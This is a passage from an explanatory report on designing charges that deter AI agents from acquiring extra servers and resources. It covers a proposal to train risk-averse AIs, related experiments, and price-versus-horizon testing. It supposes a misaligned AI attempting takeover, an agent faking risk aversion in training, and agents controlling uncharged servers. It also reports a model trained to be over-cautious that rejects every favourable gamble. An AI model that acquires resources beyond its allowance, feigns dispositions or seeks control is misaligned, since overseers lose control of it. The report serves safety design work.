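| Price of 20 per 30-step lease | 0 | 0 | Yes |
| Price of 20, one-step horizon | 0 | 0 | Only with approval |

The holding charge of 0.6 and the short lease do best here. They are similar, since the lease costs about 0.67 per step, paid in advance. Both depend on the estimate of the benefit and would fail if an ordinary server saved 0.7 per step. A designer who doubts the estimate, or who worries mainly about the total number of servers, should add a cap.

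### Making extra resources matter less

These remedies mostly change what the agent pays or how long it benefits. Forethought's *Risk-Averse AIs* (2026), a proposal from a research organisation, would change how much the agent values resources. It recommends training AI systems so that each additional unit of money or computing power matters less to them than the one before. The suggested utility for wealth *w* is

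*u*(*w*) = 1 − e^(−α*w*),

where α sets how quickly extra wealth loses its importance. With α at 0.01 per dollar, an agent prefers 40 dollars for certain to an even chance of 100 dollars or nothing. Its utility can never exceed 1, and 400 dollars already brings it to 0.98.

The main purpose is to make it cheap to buy cooperation from a misaligned AI, one with goals its developers did not intend. Suppose the AI has a 50 per cent chance of seizing control of everything and would end up with nothing if it failed. It also believes there is a 51 per cent chance that people will pay what they promise if it cooperates. An agent that maximises expected resources would want nearly everything as payment. An agent with α at 0.01 would accept about 394 dollars, which Forethought converts to roughly 10 cents a day if the agent discounts at 10 per cent a year. Even if α were ten thousand times smaller,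 the payment would be about 1,000 dollars a day.

Such training would not stop the agent from buying a server whose savings are certain, but it could deter a risky purchase. Suppose the server either works for the whole run or fails at once, and the agent applies the same curve to units of reward. Over 1,000 steps, an agent that maximises expected reward buys if the server has more than a 4 per cent chance of working, while the risk-averse agent requires about 18 per cent. Extending the run to a million steps lowers the first agent's threshold to 0.004 per cent but leaves the risk-averse agent's at about 18 per cent.

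One objection is that it would be safer to build agents that do not care about acquiring resources at all. Forethought accepts that this may be true but expects such agents to be very difficult to build. Many training tasks require an agent to obtain resources, so training is likely to reinforce the drive to acquire them. Forethought therefore proposes to shape this drive instead of removing it.

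An agent that is too risk-averse (with too high an α) would rather steal 10 dollars with near certainty than cooperate for a 51 per cent chance of 394 dollars. No payment deters an AI that thinks a takeover is more likely to succeed than people are to pay. The proposal is therefore most useful for systems that still have a substantial chance of failing at a takeover.

Payment is also a weak incentive for work that nobody can yet evaluate, such as much AI safety research. Forethought suggests paying later, once people can judge the results. A five-year delay would raise the 394 dollars to about 633, and the AI would have to trust the promise for that long. Risk aversion can also make an agent refuse a useful instruction because it slightly raises the chance of a catastrophe, so Forethought advises against combining risk aversion with the unconstrained goal of maximising welfare.

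The hardest question is whether the training would hold at high stakes. Developers can train an agent on small gambles but not on real chances to take over the world, and an agent with other aims might fake risk aversion during training. In *Out-of-Distribution Generalization of Risk Aversion in Language Models*, Zhang, Okoroafor and colleagues (2026) trained an 8-billion-parameter model to choose cautiously at low stakes. Forethought describes the transfer of this caution to astronomically high stakes as substantial but imperfect.

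Dhoot, Pandey and colleagues (2026), in *Character Training for Risk-Averse Agents*, trained four models from the Qwen and Gemma families to behave as if they had been given a description of a risk-averse character. The two Gemma models nearly matched copies that were actually given the description, while the Qwen models improved much less. The Gemma models' caution about money also carried over strongly to hours of computing time. But the larger Gemma model became too cautious and rejected every favourable gamble in a set of close decisions.

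The training barely changed the models' stated interest in wealth, as one would expect if it changes attitudes to risk without removing the desire for more. All four models also expressed a stronger preference for immediate rewards. If that preference carried over to purchases, it would shorten their planning horizon and lower their break-even prices, so a designer who adds this training should test the charge again afterwards. Elliott Thornley, who wrote the proposal with William MacAskill, is a co-author of both experiments. Dhoot and colleagues mainly tested the models on hypothetical gambles, and neither experiment establishes how a risk-averse model would treat a purchase that pays for itself over time.

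### Testing price against horizon

The test offers the same finished agent the same server at several prices, in runs of several lengths. For the audit, the runs could last 30, 100, 300 and 1,000 steps, and the prices could be 0, 10, 20, 40, 80, 160, 320 and 640. The designer then finds the highest price at which the agent buys in runs of each length. If the agent does not discount, the horizon it acts on is

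*n* = *c*/*b*,

where *c* is that highest price and *b* the benefit per step. An agent that buys at 40 but refuses at 80 is acting on a horizon of between 80 and 160 steps. Trying more prices between 40 and 80 would narrow the range.

The next table gives the highest price that three ideal agents would pay.

| Length of run | Counts the whole run | Looks at most 100 steps ahead | Discount factor of 0.99 |
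|---|---|---|---|
| 30 | 15 | 15 | 13.0 |
| 100 | 50 | 50 | 31.7 |
| 300 | 150 | 50 | 47.5 |
| 1,000 | 500 | 50 | 50.0 |

Runs of 30 steps hardly distinguish these agents, although over 1,000 steps one of them would accept a charge ten times as high as the others would. The agent that looks 100 steps ahead can be told apart from the one that discounts in runs of 100 steps, but not in runs of 1,000. For the agent that discounts, *c*/*b* in a long run gives the effective horizon.

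The grid should include a price of zero, because if the agent ignores a free server, its refusal at 20 is not evidence that the price deterred it. The highest price should exceed the break-even price for the longest run. An agent that pays 640 in a run of 1,000 steps appears to have a horizon of at least 1,280 steps, which is longer than the run. Either the designer has underestimated the benefit, or the agent habitually acquires servers regardless of how much they save.

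The test should use a server that does not wear out. If the server lost 1 per cent of its usefulness per step, an agent that looks 1,000 steps ahead would pay only 50 for it, and dividing that by 0.5 would give a horizon of 100. An error in *b* matters just as much, since halving the estimate doubles the apparent horizon.

A finished agent usually receives no reward while it works, so the price has to appear in something it can observe, such as a budget or a score it is instructed to maximise. The designer should state the length of the run in the instructions for some tests and leave it out for others. The designer should also offer the server at different points in a long run. At a price of 20, an agent that counts every remaining step should stop buying when fewer than 40 are left.

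Language models may not give a clear result. Rios-Sialer and colleagues note that researchers have to infer a model's discounting from its choices and check that it stays stable across contexts. *Sparks of Rationality* (2026) had models choose between a smaller sum soon and a larger sum later, varying the delay and the extra money for waiting. Most models, including several that reason before answering, did not choose in the regular pattern that ordinary discounting predicts. A designer should therefore repeat each offer, vary the wording and order, and check that the agent buys less often as the price rises and more often as the run gets longer. If it doesn't, the designer cannot infer a single horizon from its choices, and the safest guide is the highest price it ever paid.

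The same grid can test a holding charge, but here the agent should stop buying at a charge of about 0.5 regardless of run length. If it refuses to buy at 0.6 in short runs but buys in long ones, the benefit probably grows with time or includes something the designer left out.

### Signs that a charge is failing

The clearest warning sign is that the agent buys only in longer runs. This means the agent weighs future savings and the charge's effect depends on the length of the run, so extending the runs again may bring more purchases. A designer who cannot do many long runs can look for the same pattern in a few long runs at low prices. If the highest price the agent accepts doubles from 15 to 30 when the run goes from 30 to 60 steps, that price may rise further in longer runs.

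Another warning sign is that the agent controls more units than it has been charged for. If the accounts record one charge but the agent is using 12 servers, it was not charged for the other 11, and this growth can make the first server worth almost any price. The count should include servers the agent built, rented or received from other agents.

A charge can also fail by deterring worthwhile purchases. The designer should include the urgent job in the audit and confirm that the agent still buys a server for it. The designer should also measure how well the agent does its work, because a fall in purchases alone doesn't show that the charge is set correctly.

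The tool-call experiments by Ye and colleagues show how easily a designer could miss this. They trained each model with two prices per call, and a tag in the prompt selected which applied. The 59 per cent cut in calls on GAIA came from the 9-billion-parameter model under the higher price. Its success rate there hardly changed, yet about a fifth of the calls it had stopped making were necessary. On 2Wiki, where questions require facts from several sources, its success rate fell from 75.8 to 63.2 per cent. Most of those questions needed only two pieces of information, so there were fewer wasted calls to remove.

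Under the lower price, the same model scored 70.4 per cent on 2Wiki, so changing the tag recovered more than half of the loss without retraining. On GAIA, its success rate under the lower price was 43.8 per cent, up from 40.2 per cent before training, and it made 46 per cent fewer calls. When Ye and colleagues trained a version with the same price under both tags, the tag that asked for more effort led to more calls but only 40.6 per cent success. A designer who expects an agent's jobs to vary could likewise train it under several charges, then choose among them when a job's length and urgency are known.
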